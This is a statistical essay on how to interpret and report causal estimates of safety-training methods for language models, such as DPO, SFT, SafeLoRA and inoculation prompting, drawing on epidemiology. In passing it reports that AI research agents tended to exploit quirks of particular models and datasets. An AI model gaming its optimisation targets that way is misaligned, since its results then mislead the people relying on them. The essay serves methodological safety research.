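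Selection can also favour versions that were lucky on a pass-or-fail check. In a separate week-long search on a model with 72 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the untrained model. The winner passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Twelve versions with higher scores were rejected, all at least partly because they failed this check. If Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement, the winner might fail too.

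### The search as the treatment

The collection does tell us what this search procedure achieves at this budget. Let k̂ be the version that a search selects, and let Y be its result on a fresh test. For a given failure and target model, the effect is

E[Y(k̂)] - E[Y(0)],

where Y(0) is the result for the untrained model and the first average runs over repeated searches. The treatment includes the agents, the 48 hours, the half-hour of training per proposal, the benchmarks and the selection rule. In VanderWeele and Hernan's terms it is a policy.

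The proposals no longer have to be independent, because learning from earlier scores is part of the treatment. But each search now counts as one observation, so the 1,601 proposals amount to ten, one for each failure.

Repeating the whole search shows how much its result varies. For deception, the reported search closed 82% of the gap, and Anthropic gives an average of 85% over several searches, so the reported search was not unusually lucky. But the 85% is still biased upward, because it averages the highest score from each search.

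Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours per idea to propose training methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best proposal beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, the human proposals closed an average of 20% of the gap. But the researchers couldn't see a score and try again, so the study compares a whole search of about 150 attempts with single attempts. That comparison is useful for someone deciding whether to pay for such a search, but it doesn't show whether agents or people have better ideas.

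In a more even comparison, Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, matched by failure and target model. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues report the highest scores for both groups, so the upward bias should largely cancel out.

Results may change when the procedure moves to another task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier used similar agents to find ways of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The Decoder reports that their best method recovered 94% of the performance gap on new mathematics tasks but only 47% on coding tasks, and that Anthropic found the agents tended to exploit quirks of particular models and datasets.

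The same design can compare training methods, if researchers restrict what each search may try. Chen and colleagues did this for sycophancy:

| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| SFT with unmodified public data | 6.0% |
| SFT with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| SFT plus self-distillation, with any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Every search produced at least 150 proposals, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain the low SFT scores. Chen and colleagues ran each search only once, and when they repeated searches in a related experiment, the results varied by more than the differences of up to 12 points they were trying to measure. The gap between 18.7% and 26.4% could therefore be noise. The gap of at least 20 points between SFT alone and the unrestricted search is harder to attribute to noise. Chen and colleagues also compared these searches only on the benchmarks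 that the agents were optimizing for.

None of the searches was limited to preference optimisation. To compare it with SFT, researchers would need to run several searches limited to each method for each failure, allow the same number of proposals in every search, and give every winner a fresh test.

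## When a pooled estimate can be interpreted

A pooled estimate gives one figure for a method by averaging over whichever versions are in the data. In the five comparisons so far, those versions came from very different places:

| Comparison | Who chose the versions, and how | Are the versions on record? | What differed between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning against the released model | Researchers, mostly from popular datasets and standard settings | Yes, except with closed models | The size of the effect and sometimes its direction |
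| DPO against its rivals | Researchers, by searching grids or by tuning only their own method | In the grid studies, but often not elsewhere | The size of the gap and the order of the methods |
| The same methods on different starting models | Researchers, with one setting for all models or a separate search on each | Yes | The order of the methods |
| Inoculation prompting | Researchers, by writing instructions and sometimes keeping the best | Yes | The size of the effect, from almost complete protection to none |
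| The 1,601 fine-tunes | AI agents, after seeing earlier scores | Yes | Unclear, because the agents mostly used one method per failure |

Most of these studies record which versions they used, whereas hospitals may have no record of which surgeon operated. The agents' proposals are especially well documented. Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper on its objective, data and settings before training, and a monitor rejected any paper that left out a detail someone would need to repeat the run. But nobody has recorded how often developers use each version in practice.

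A pooled comparison of two methods is safe to interpret when four conditions hold:

- The versions make no difference to the outcome, or the researchers state how common each version is and the mix resembles the intended use.
- Nothing that the researchers have left unadjusted influences both the method and the version.
- The researchers tried both methods in comparable circumstances.
- They used the same selection rule for both methods.

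### Irrelevant versions or a known mix

Pooling does no harm if every version gives the same outcome. DPO on the Arabic safety data came close, since changing the order of the data moved the scores by less than a point. But the order can matter for one outcome and not for another. In an experiment in *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), the answers in the two halves of the training data followed incompatible conventions. The arrangement of the data had no measurable effect on the model's capability, but it strongly affected which convention the model adopted.

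Chance differences between versions are easy to mistake for real ones. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, the largest difference between recipes on any one dataset was 0.062, just above the 0.054 that three seeds per recipe can reliably detect. Two exact repeats of the comparison gave differences of 0.010 and -0.015. The 0.054 threshold is suited to a single comparison chosen in advance, but the largest of many differences will often exceed it by chance.

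The opposite mistake is to assume that versions are interchangeable because a test found no significant difference between them. In Li's comparison of 20 preference methods, a real difference had to be about 7 points for the test to have a good chance of detecting it, so the test could miss a 4-point difference between two versions.

If the versions do matter, the average depends on how much weight each one gets. Taraghi and colleagues gave LoRA far less weight than developers do, so their average correctly describes their experiments but is a poor guide to what a typical developer should expect.

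We can sometimes be sure of an effect's direction without knowing the mix of versions. An average of version-specific effects must lie between the smallest and largest of them. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on Alpaca with eight combinations of learning rate and batch size, and the harmfulness rate rose by between 15.5 and 46.1 percentage points. Any mix of those eight versions therefore makes that model less safe, and only the amount depends on the mix. When some version-specific effects are positive and others negative, as in many comparisons between DPO and its rivals, the direction also depends on the mix.

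### No common cause of method and version

A method's inventors tend to use it more and tune it better than other researchers do. So an average over published results fails the second condition unless researchers can adjust for who ran each experiment.

A grid study by one team usually passes, because the team runs every method itself. A factor that influences only the version does not bias the comparison of methods. Li trained the 7B model with LoRA and smaller models without it, so model size determined part of the version. But every method at 7B used LoRA, so the comparison between methods at that size is fair in this respect. Comparing 7B results with 1.5B results is harder, because both model size and the use of LoRA changed.

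Researchers can rule out common causes by choosing both the method and the version at random. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that all their assumptions about confounding hold in such a trial. The trial would be difficult to arrange in a hospital, where patients would have to accept a randomly chosen surgeon. In a training experiment, a short program can randomly pick the method, then the dataset and learning rate from a published list.

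### Comparable circumstances

For every kind of starting model and every safety problem in the comparison, the data must include runs with both methods. The agents' proposals for reward hacking do not meet this condition, because all 44 used preference optimisation. Researchers can exclude reward hacking and compare the methods on the remaining safety problems, but their conclusion then applies only to those problems.

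Having some runs with each method isn't enough to interpret a pooled estimate if the circumstances favour one method. For example, the agents' two attempts at reinforcement learning each had only about half an hour on one GPU.

The judge and the test prompts are also part of the test conditions. If the judge makes more errors on one method's responses, as Llama Guard can with single-letter answers, the methods have not been tested under the same conditions.

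### The same selection rule

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate LoRA checkpoint with both the most accurate and the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint. In four of their sixteen combinations of model and task, SafeLoRA looks more harmful than LoRA if its most accurate checkpoint is used, but less harmful if its safest is used. For Llama-3.1-8B on Science10k, for example, the harmfulness rate is 3.6% with LoRA, 6.7% with the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint and 3.3% with the safest.

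The rule for selecting checkpoints also affects the average. In the eight combinations that used GSM8K or Science10k, the answers are long enough for the judge to work reasonably well. Across these combinations, SafeLoRA lowers the mean harmful-response rate by 1.5 points if both methods use their most accurate checkpoint. The reduction doubles to 3.0 points if SafeLoRA uses its safest checkpoint while the other method still uses its most accurate one.

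Unequal selection can also affect a comparison between a new procedure and an established one. Chen and colleagues used agents run by Claude Sonnet 5 to fine-tune an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of the more than 50 solutions the agents tried in about 60 hours reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agents optimised for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, while Anthropic's training presumably had many other aims. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures they measured.

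The number of candidates is also part of the rule, because keeping the best of 192 runs is different from keeping the best of 40. Giving each method the same number of runs is not always the fairest choice. If one method costs a quarter as much to train, a developer with a fixed budget could try four times as many versions of it, and a comparison at equal cost should allow for the extra versions.

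### Causal estimates and useful ones

An estimate can be causally sound and still be of little use to a particular reader. If a laboratory randomises the method and always applies it carefully, the difference in outcomes is a causal effect of the method as that laboratory applies it, but a small team that would apply it carelessly can't rely on the figure. An estimate can be interpreted causally only if the conditions on common causes and comparable circumstances hold, and if it is clear which versions the treatment includes and how they are selected. How useful it is depends on how closely those versions resemble the ones the reader would use.

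König and colleagues describe an ideal experiment in which researchers train many models with and without a treatment and compare the average outcomes. The result is a causal effect whether the models all use the same recipe or many different ones, but a developer who has already chosen a recipe needs the effect for that recipe.

Recording which version each person received can make a causal estimate useful in other populations. In one of Lundberg's examples, researchers send people a notification to encourage them to take a ten-minute walk. The notification might arrive on an iPhone or an Android phone, or not arrive at all. If it works better on iPhones, a trial in a town where most people have iPhones would overestimate the effect in a town where most people have Android phones. If the researchers had recorded the type of phone, they could reweight the results for each type to match the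 second town. This works if the towns differ only in how the notification arrives, but not if people in the second town are also less willing to walk.

The same calculation works for training methods. If a study reports each version separately, readers can weight the results by how often each version occurs in their own intended use. They can't do this for versions missing from the study.

Some readers don't need a causal estimate. A company choosing between two finished models, one trained with DPO and the other with SFT, wants to know which is safer. The training method is a useful clue even if models trained with DPO tend to be safer only because careful developers prefer DPO. In that case, though, a developer would not make its models safer just by switching to DPO.

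### Seeds, versions and the error of an average

Even when all four conditions hold, researchers can badly underestimate the uncertainty of a pooled estimate. Write the result of version k with seed s as

μ + v_k + e_ks,

where μ is the method's average over the version distribution, v_k is how far version k is from that average, and e_ks is the effect of the seed. Let σ_v be the standard deviation between versions and σ_s the standard deviation between seeds. If researchers draw K versions independently from the version distribution and train each with S seeds, the variance of their mean is

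σ_v²/K + σ_s²/(KS).

More seeds shrink only the second term. Suppose σ_v is 6 points and σ_s is 2 points, and the researchers can afford nine training runs. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

| Nine runs | Standard error of the method's average | Standard error suggested by the seeds alone |
|---|---|---|
| One version, nine seeds | 6.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Three versions, three seeds each | 3.5 points | 0.7 points |
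| Nine versions, one seed each | 2.1 points | No repeats to calculate it from |

The 0.7 points in the top row is correct for the one version tested. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines an intervention's effect as an average over seeds with the rest of the recipe fixed, and nine seeds of one version measure that quantity well. It is a mistake to use the 0.7 in a claim about the method in general.

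The values of 6 and 2 are invented, but real ones can be further apart. The standard deviation of the harmfulness rate was 11 points across Qi and colleagues' eight combinations of learning rate and batch size, and some of that was noise from seeds. Li found that the standard deviation between seeds was typically about 2 points, though on a different task.

For a fixed number of runs, using a new version each time always gives the most precise estimate of the method's average. Repeating a version with another seed can make sense if new versions are expensive to prepare, for example because each needs its own dataset. With σ_v = 6 and σ_s = 2, a second seed for every version is worthwhile only if preparing a version costs more than 18 training runs. Researchers also need repeats to measure the seed variation itself. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* used five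 seeds for each of two datasets per model for this purpose. With the same values of σ_v and σ_s, such a design would leave an error of 4.3 points in the average over datasets, compared with 2.0 points for ten datasets with one seed each.

The formula no longer applies when versions resemble each other. Suppose 150 proposals were all based on the same early success, so that the deviations of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Their mean would have a standard error of 4.3 points, about the same as the mean of two independent versions. A large collection from one team of agents may therefore contain much less information about a method than the same number of independent versions would.

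The errors given so far are for one method. If two methods each have nine independent versions with one seed, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 3.0 points. Researchers can often reduce this by running both methods with the same data and settings, because a choice that hurts one method tends to hurt the other too. If the deviations of paired versions have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error falls to 1.7 points. SafeLoRA and plain LoRA are well suited to pairing because they can share the same run.

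### Predicting the result of a new version

A developer who trains one model gets the result of one version, which can be far from the average. To predict that result, we have to add the spread between individual runs to the uncertainty about the average. With K earlier versions and one seed each, the variance of the prediction error is

(σ_v² + σ_s²)(1 + 1/K).

With nine earlier versions, the standard error is 6.7 points for the prediction and 2.1 points for the average. Suppose the nine runs reduced harmful responses by an average of 10 points compared with the released model, and their spread matched the formula. The 95% confidence interval for the average reduction would run from about 5 to 15 points. The 95% prediction interval for a new version would run from a reduction of about 25 points to an increase of about 5. So the method would help on average, but a developer who used it once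 could end up with a model more harmful than the released one.

Adding more versions would make the confidence interval as narrow as we like, but the prediction interval would stay about 25 points wide because it includes real differences between versions. Developers can narrow the prediction interval for their own use by finding out which choices cause those differences and holding those choices constant.

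These intervals assume that the results follow a normal distribution, which is hard to check with nine runs. A simpler calculation assumes only that the new version comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Each of the ten runs is then equally likely to be the worst, so the new one has a 1 in 10 chance of doing worse than all nine earlier runs. It has an 80% chance of falling between the best and the worst of the nine. Raising that to 95% would require 39 earlier versions.

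Neither calculation applies to a developer whose data are unlike any in the study. That developer's new version does not come from the same distribution as the versions studied, so even the prediction interval may be much too narrow.

### Two versions that may or may not differ

When a condition fails, the best remedy is usually to train the missing models. An analyst with a fixed set of results can try a statistical method instead, but the available methods come from fields where studies have many more subjects.

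*Causal Inference with Two Versions of Treatment* (Hasegawa, Deshpande and colleagues, 2017) considers a treatment or comparison with two recorded versions that probably have the same effect. Analysing the versions separately leaves fewer subjects in each analysis and creates a multiple-testing problem, but ignoring them could be a mistake if their effects differ. The paper therefore reports two intervals, one for the case where the effects are the same and one for the case where they differ.

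Their example is whether playing American football in high school harms memory in later life. They compared 591 men who had played in the 1950s with 1,290 who had not, after matching them on IQ, family background and other characteristics. Some men in the comparison group had played another sport, such as baseball, and others had played none. The outcome was how many of ten words each man could recall after a delay.

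The usual 95% interval for football's effect, which treats the whole comparison group alike, runs from -0.31 to 0.10 words. Hasegawa and colleagues then calculated one interval comparing football players only with men who had played no sport, and another comparing them only with men who had played a different sport. The shortest interval that contains all three runs from -0.36 to 0.22 words. Both this interval and the usual one include zero and exclude a loss of half a word, the average decline between the ages of 65 and 72. The choice of comparison group therefore makes little difference to the conclusion.

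The usual interval keeps its normal length. A standard correction for three tests would make it 22% longer, but none is needed because the two intervals are answers to the same question under different assumptions. If the versions have the same effect, the usual interval contains it at least 95% of the time, and the wider interval always contains the usual one. If the effects differ, the wider interval can miss the lower effect on one side or the higher effect on the other, each with a probability of at most 2.5%.

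In an invented example, researchers compare DPO with no further training and use two data orders for DPO. The change in the harmful-response rate is between -8 and -2 points with all runs pooled, between -10 and -3 with shuffled data alone, and between -7 and 1 with ordered data alone. The interval covering both orders runs from -10 to 1, which includes zero, so the claim that DPO reduces harmful responses depends on the assumption that the order doesn't matter.

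Hasegawa and colleagues assume a continuous outcome and random assignment within each matched group, though they show how the intervals widen if assignment was not random. They also assume that each version changes every subject's outcome by the same amount. This is reasonable for repeated runs on one starting model, but it can't hold across models as different as those of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, where Qwen3-4B began with a harmful-response rate of 27% and Llama-3.1-8B with 5%. A method could lower Qwen's rate by 10 points but not Llama's.

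The method can work with a dozen runs, but not many fewer. Its test compares the observed difference with the differences from every other way of dividing the runs between the two treatments. With three runs on each side there are only 20 ways, so the one-sided p-value can't be below 5%. A two-sided 95% interval needs 2.5% on each side, so it would be unbounded. With four runs on each side there are 70 ways, enough for a bounded interval. Researchers would need four runs of each version and four of the comparison, all on the same starting model.

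### Allowing for hidden versions

If nobody recorded the versions, an analyst can ask how large the resulting bias would have to be to change the conclusion. In *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, Knaeble, Lin and colleagues distinguish a treatment that comes about naturally from the same treatment when someone intervenes to impose it. People may get different versions in the two situations. Let ψ be the average difference between treatment and comparison when both come about naturally, and τ the difference when someone imposes them. The bias from versions is B = ψ - τ. If the data show that ψ is between L and U, then

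L - B ≤ τ ≤ U - B.

They illustrate this with invented data on golf. Players who use a putter for their second shot on a short hole finish in two strokes or fewer 10% of the time, compared with 1% for players who use an iron. After allowing for differences in skill, using assumptions about how predictable each shot is, Knaeble and colleagues estimate that ψ is between 5 and 43 percentage points. But players usually putt when the ball is already on the green. The position of the ball is a hidden version of "putting" and could plausibly account for a B of 5 points or more, so putting itself might have no effect.

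In a large randomised trial, L and U both equal the observed difference, and only B remains uncertain. A Covid-19 vaccine trial with 43,448 participants found that vaccination lowered the share who fell ill by 0.71 percentage points. Neither the participants nor the observers knew who had received the vaccine, so B was probably close to zero. If the participants had known, those vaccinated might have taken fewer precautions and the others more, and the trial would have measured the combined effect of the vaccine and those changes in behaviour.

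Engineers nearly always know which method they are using, and they may take more care with one they invented. Suppose a new method has a harmful-response rate 6 points below the old one, so ψ = -6. If the inventors' extra care accounts for between 2 and 5 of those points, then B is between -5 and -2, and τ is between -4 and -1. The new method would still be better when other people used it, but by only 1 to 4 points. If the extra care accounted for more than 6 points, the new method would be worse than the old one.

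The full method does not suit a handful of training runs. It assumes that the treatment and the outcome each have two values, and that the population is large enough for the observed frequencies to be close to the true probabilities. Each run counts as one member of the population, however many prompts the researchers test it on. The subtraction in the example is still a useful check for a small study if the researchers also allow for sampling error. The analyst has to choose B by judgement, because it can't be estimated from the data. In a training study, though, another team could estimate B by running both methods with equal care.

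### Estimating the effects of unrecorded versions

Yoshikawa and Kawano go further and try to recover the effects of individual versions from the outcomes alone. Suppose the harmful-response rates of many DPO runs form two clusters, one around 4% and the other around 12%. It would be natural to suspect that there are two versions. Their method turns this idea into a statistical model called a mixture of experts:

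f(y | t, x) = Σ_v π_tv(x) f_tv(y | x).

Here f(y | t, x) is the distribution of outcomes among subjects with treatment t and characteristics x. Each "expert" f_tv is a normal distribution for one hidden version v, and π_tv(x) is the probability of getting that version. To fit the model, a computer starts from a guess, calculates how likely each subject is to have received each version, refits the model using those probabilities, and repeats the last two steps until the fit stops improving. A weighted average then estimates what the outcome would be if everyone received a particular version.

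Yoshikawa and Kawano make four causal assumptions. Consistency must hold for each treatment and version. The recorded characteristics must include everything that influences both the outcome and the choice of treatment or version. Every kind of subject must have some chance of getting every version. Each hidden component of the model must correspond to one or more real versions, and real versions that share a component must give each subject the same outcome. The analyst must also choose the number of components and the right form for each part of the model.

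The method needs a lot of data even when all of this is true. In simulations where the real difference between two versions was 1, estimates from 500 subjects in the noisier setting averaged about 0.5 with ten characteristics and about 0.15 with twenty. With 2,000 subjects and ten characteristics, they averaged about 0.8.

Yoshikawa and Kawano also applied the method to data on 4,600 children from an experiment on class size in Tennessee. When they assumed two hidden versions of "small class", the estimated average mathematics scores were 482 and 503. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 458 to 512 and from 467 to 582, so even with thousands of pupils it was unclear whether the two versions differed.

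A handful of training runs is therefore far too few. The 1,601 agents' proposals might be numerous enough, but their versions are already on record, and the method requires independent observations, which the proposals are not. The method could more plausibly be used on the tens of thousands of public adapters on Hugging Face, if their developers haven't documented the training. But two clusters of harmful-response rates could come from two starting models instead of two versions of a method, so the analyst would at least need to know which model each adapter was trained on.

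## How to state an effect estimate

Researchers who report that "preference optimisation makes models safer" leave readers to guess which versions they mean. Nobody could list every detail of a training run, so researchers have to decide how much is enough. Epidemiologists have argued about this for years, often using obesity as the example.

### How precisely must a treatment be specified?

Miguel Hernán, VanderWeele's co-author on versions of treatment, asks for a lot of detail in a causal question. His 2016 article "Does water kill?" starts from the London cholera epidemic of 1854, when John Snow worked out that the water was killing people. Lundberg shows how Hernán makes the title question more precise. Hernán specifies fresh water, then a swig of it, then a swig from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September. He adds the comparison, drinking only from other pumps, and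 specifies that the drinker doesn't start rehydration treatment if diarrhoea begins. He advises adding detail "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, criticised studies of obesity and mortality for not specifying how people's weight would change. Different ways of changing it could lead to different death rates even if people ended up with the same body mass index. Hernán and Robins illustrate the problem with Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms by the age of 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more. "Gaining 20 kilograms" is therefore too vague to determine his outcome, whereas "taking a weight-loss pill" would be specific enough.

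Hernán and Robins call complete precision "neither necessary nor possible". A study of running doesn't need to specify whether people run clockwise around the park, because experts agree that the direction doesn't matter. The experts could be wrong, and a question that seems clear today may seem vague later.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl thinks obesity has an effect of its own, however people become obese. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he defines this effect by imagining a minimal intervention that makes someone obese and changes nothing else directly, even though nobody could carry it out. Similarly, tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is, even though we can change the pressure only by changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of air. He argues that by Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on anything.

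For Pearl, consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals, so a study can't violate it. His earlier paper *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* argues that if versions of a treatment have side effects, researchers should include those effects in their causal model. He also thinks that effects like that of obesity are useful to know. The effect of smoking on cancer, for example, is more stable across cultures than the effect of banning cigarette advertisements, and knowing it helps us predict the results of many policies.

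Other critics worry that Hernán's approach restricts the questions researchers may ask. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) point out that heat waves cause deaths although nobody can prevent a heat wave, and that scientists considered high cholesterol a cause of heart disease long before statins could lower it. Defenders reply that an intervention has to be well defined but needn't be feasible. In *Authors' Reply to VanderWeele et al.*, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) respond that the approach leaves unclear what an intervention is.

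Hernán and Robins point out that a study can imply an intervention even when researchers don't specify one. For example, a study that compares obese and non-obese people at age 40 corresponds to a trial that makes obese people thin overnight, perhaps by massive liposuction. Researchers can easily overlook this implied trial, which nobody would propose. If they can't specify an intervention, Hernán and Robins advise them to claim only that obesity predicts death.

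### What this means for "preference optimisation"

Pearl and Hernán are closer on preference optimisation than on obesity, because preference optimisation is something developers do, while obesity is a state. Pearl says that instructions such as "paint the wall red or blue", which leave part of the action open, produce a range of values, and that we need further assumptions to get a single one. "Use preference optimisation" is such an instruction, because it allows DPO, SimPO or ORPO with many possible datasets and settings. Hernán would call its effect vague and Pearl would call it a range, but neither could accept a single figure without knowing more about the versions.

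Pearl and Hernán would disagree more about a model's internal state. Wang and colleagues suggested that a model loses its safety once its weights drift too far. Pearl would accept a question about the effect of drift itself, but Hernán would ask what caused the drift, since a high learning rate and a long training run might move the weights equally far but leave the model with different behaviour. A developer choosing settings needs an answer to Hernán's question, though knowing the effect of drift could help predict what untested settings will do.

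Vandenbroucke and colleagues' concern applies best to early findings. For example, "Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe" is vague, but it is a good reason to test models again after fine-tuning, even though it doesn't help anyone choose between two ways of fine-tuning.

How much detail is enough also depends on the outcome. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, gives the example of total cholesterol, which combines a kind that protects against heart disease with a kind that promotes it. Two people with the same total can have very different risks, so "lowering total cholesterol" is ambiguous in a study of heart disease, though it might be clear enough in a study of another outcome. Similarly, "DPO" is specific enough for the claim that the method needs no separate reward model, but not for a claim about its effect on harmful responses.

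Researchers who train models can often check whether a missing detail matters by training several models that differ only in that detail. This check is much harder in epidemiology. Changing the order of the Arabic safety data moved scores by less than a point, so a claim about those models can leave out the order. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, changing the learning rate and batch size moved Llama-2's harmfulness rate by up to 30 points, so a claim about that model has to include both settings.

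*Estimating the causal effects of income on health* suggests that perhaps no exposure in epidemiology satisfies consistency in the strictest sense. It recommends stating clearly which exposures and comparisons an estimate combines, instead of only trying to remove the variation.

### The parts of a complete statement

For a comparison of safety training methods, a complete statement has eight parts:

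| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| Method and comparison | What each group of models received, including earlier stages such as SFT |
| Starting models | The exact releases, and any fine-tuning they had already been through |
| Set of versions | The data and settings used with each method, and how the researchers drew them |
| Selection rule and tuning budget | How many versions the researchers tried with each method, and how they chose which to report |
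| Outcome and judge | The test prompts, any system prompt, the judge and the cutoff for a harmful response |
| Average effect | The difference between the methods, the weight of each version and the uncertainty |
| Spread | The result of each version, or at least the range |
| Worst version | Its settings and its harmful-response rate |

Suppose researchers compare DPO with SFT on one 8B model. They draw eight preference datasets at random from a published list of forty, and use the preferred answers as the targets for SFT. For each method and dataset they try three learning rates and keep the model that best follows ordinary instructions. These are the invented percentages of harmful responses:

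| Dataset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| DPO | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Difference | -7 | -6 | -5 | -4 | -3 | -2 | -1 | +4 | -3 |

The researchers could report the result like this:

> On this 8B model, DPO gave harmful responses 3 percentage points less often than SFT on average (7% against 10%, 95% confidence interval for the reduction 0.1 to 5.9 points). The average gives equal weight to eight datasets drawn at random from a list of forty. For each method and dataset, we chose one of three learning rates by instruction-following score. DPO's results ranged from 7 points better than SFT to 4 points worse, and its worst version gave harmful responses 15% of the time.

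They would also have to name the model, the datasets, the earlier training stages, the test prompts and the judge. All of this fits in a paragraph and a short table.

The "worst version" of DPO can mean the one that compares worst with SFT or the one with the highest rate of harmful responses. DPO compares worst with SFT on dataset 8, but the DPO model trained on that dataset gives only 7% harmful responses. The most harmful DPO model comes from dataset 5, where DPO is still 3 points better than SFT. Both datasets matter to someone choosing between the methods, but dataset 5 is the main concern for someone who has already chosen DPO.

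The worst result is probably partly bad luck, so researchers should retest that version with new seeds and prompts and report the new result, even if it is much better. They should call that version the worst of the eight tried, because an untried dataset could be worse.

Because the datasets are a random draw from a published list, the average is an estimate for that list. Researchers who use the datasets they happen to know shouldn't present their average as an estimate for developers in general.

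### The worst plausible version or the deployed one?

A developer deciding whether to release a model it has already trained should test that model. It doesn't need an estimate for the method. The method's other versions matter only if the developer plans to train again.

The worst plausible version matters when other people will choose the version and nobody will check the result. Suppose a company lets customers fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat. In Qi and colleagues' experiments with Alpaca, the harmfulness rate reached 46.4% with the worst combination of learning rate and batch size, but no more than 23.6% at the lower learning rate. Allowing only the lower learning rate would therefore roughly halve the worst case in these experiments, though other datasets could do more damage.

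Which choices are plausible depends on who is choosing. For ordinary customers, they might include popular datasets and the settings in official guides. For attackers, they include everything the service accepts.

If many teams will use a method and every harmful response does about the same damage, the total damage depends on the average version. But the average is a poor guide if a single very unsafe model could cause a disaster. Suppose 1% of versions are that unsafe and 500 teams each choose a version independently. The chance that at least one team ends up with such a model is

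1 - 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

Choosing a method by its worst version can lead to more harmful responses overall. In the earlier invented example, method A gives 4% harmful responses when teams apply it carefully and 12% when they don't, while method B always gives 8%. A regulator who looks only at the worst version would choose B. But if 90% of teams were careful, A would average 4.8%, well below B's 8%. It would be better to require A and test every model before release, if the test can reliably identify the careless runs.

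### Three claims rewritten

**"Fine-tuning on harmless data makes models less safe."** Qi and colleagues' experiments with different settings support a narrower statement:

> GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to 330 harmful instructions. Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of the responses got the worst rating. After one epoch of full fine-tuning on Alpaca, with its safety-related examples removed, the share ranged from 15.8% to 46.4% across eight combinations of learning rate and batch size.

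The result here is best stated as a range. The eight rates average 28.3%, but the four combinations with the lower learning rate average 19.0% and the four with the higher one average 37.5%, so the overall average depends on how many of each the researchers happened to include.

**"SimPO is better than DPO."** Ahrabian and colleagues' results support this statement:

> We trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF using SimPO with 192 combinations of settings and DPO with 40. A reward model compared the resulting models' answers to HH-RLHF prompts. When we compared each method's 75th-percentile run, SimPO's answer scored higher on 54.3% of prompts and DPO's on 44.3%. For the best runs, the shares were 51.1% and 47.5%. Many DPO runs were worse than the supervised model they started from.

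This version shows that SimPO's advantage is larger for a developer who can't search for the best settings. It doesn't use the word "safer" because the reward model scored the answers' general quality.

**"Inoculation prompting stops a model from learning a bad trait."** Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with Hitler's biography supports something like this:

> After training on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to a test question. When we added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to training, the share was at most 1% in seven of ten runs, but in one run the instruction failed to suppress the persona. A second instruction suppressed it in every run.

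The statement has to specify that these results are for one test question, because other prompts brought the persona back for some seeds. A developer whose users write their own prompts also needs the results for those other prompts.

### Reporting standards in medicine and machine learning

Medicine has reporting standards that cover many of the same details. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) recommends that researchers who can't run a randomised trial treat their analysis of existing data as an attempt to imitate one. This imagined trial is called the *target trial*. Its protocol specifies who is eligible, which treatments the trial compares, how it assigns people to them, the outcomes, the start and end of follow-up, and the causal contrast, which is the comparison the researchers want to make.

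Most of these items have a counterpart in training. The eligible subjects are the starting models, and the causal contrast is the estimand. Follow-up is easy to forget because researchers usually test a model right after safety training. If customers will fine-tune the model later, researchers may need to test it again after fine-tuning.

A protocol can leave out choices that affect the result. Hernán and Robins imagine two trials of an operation with the same protocol and identical populations. In one trial, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients, and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients get a surgeon regardless of risk, and many more die. The protocol didn't specify how to match patients with surgeons. Researchers sometimes leave such choices open on purpose, so that the trial reflects ordinary practice, but then readers need to know what the doctors did.

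The TIDieR checklist (Template for Intervention Description and Replication), which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2014, helps with this. Its twelve items include the materials, the procedures, who provided the treatment, and how much they gave and how often. They also include whether the researchers tailored the treatment to each person or modified it during the study, and how closely people followed the plan. In training, the items on tailoring and modification would cover a learning rate tuned separately for each model and a setting that engineers changed halfway through a run.

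Poor descriptions of treatments make studies hard to combine later, because a reviewer can't adjust for differences that nobody described. *Testing the Stable Unit Treatment Variance Assumption (SUTVA) Within Cochrane Reviews* looks at treatments to prevent pneumonia in patients on ventilators. The trials of one treatment, TAP, used at least a dozen different regimens, and trial reports often gave a poor account of when treatment stopped.

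The machine learning benchmark AlgoPerf compares training algorithms, such as the rules for updating a model's weights, by how quickly they reach a target score on fixed hardware. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) has a section titled "We Cannot Compare Families of Training Algorithms, Only Specific Instances". For this reason, each AlgoPerf entry includes its tuning procedure. The paper also notes a conflict of interest when the inventors of a technique are the main source of evidence for it and control the baselines.

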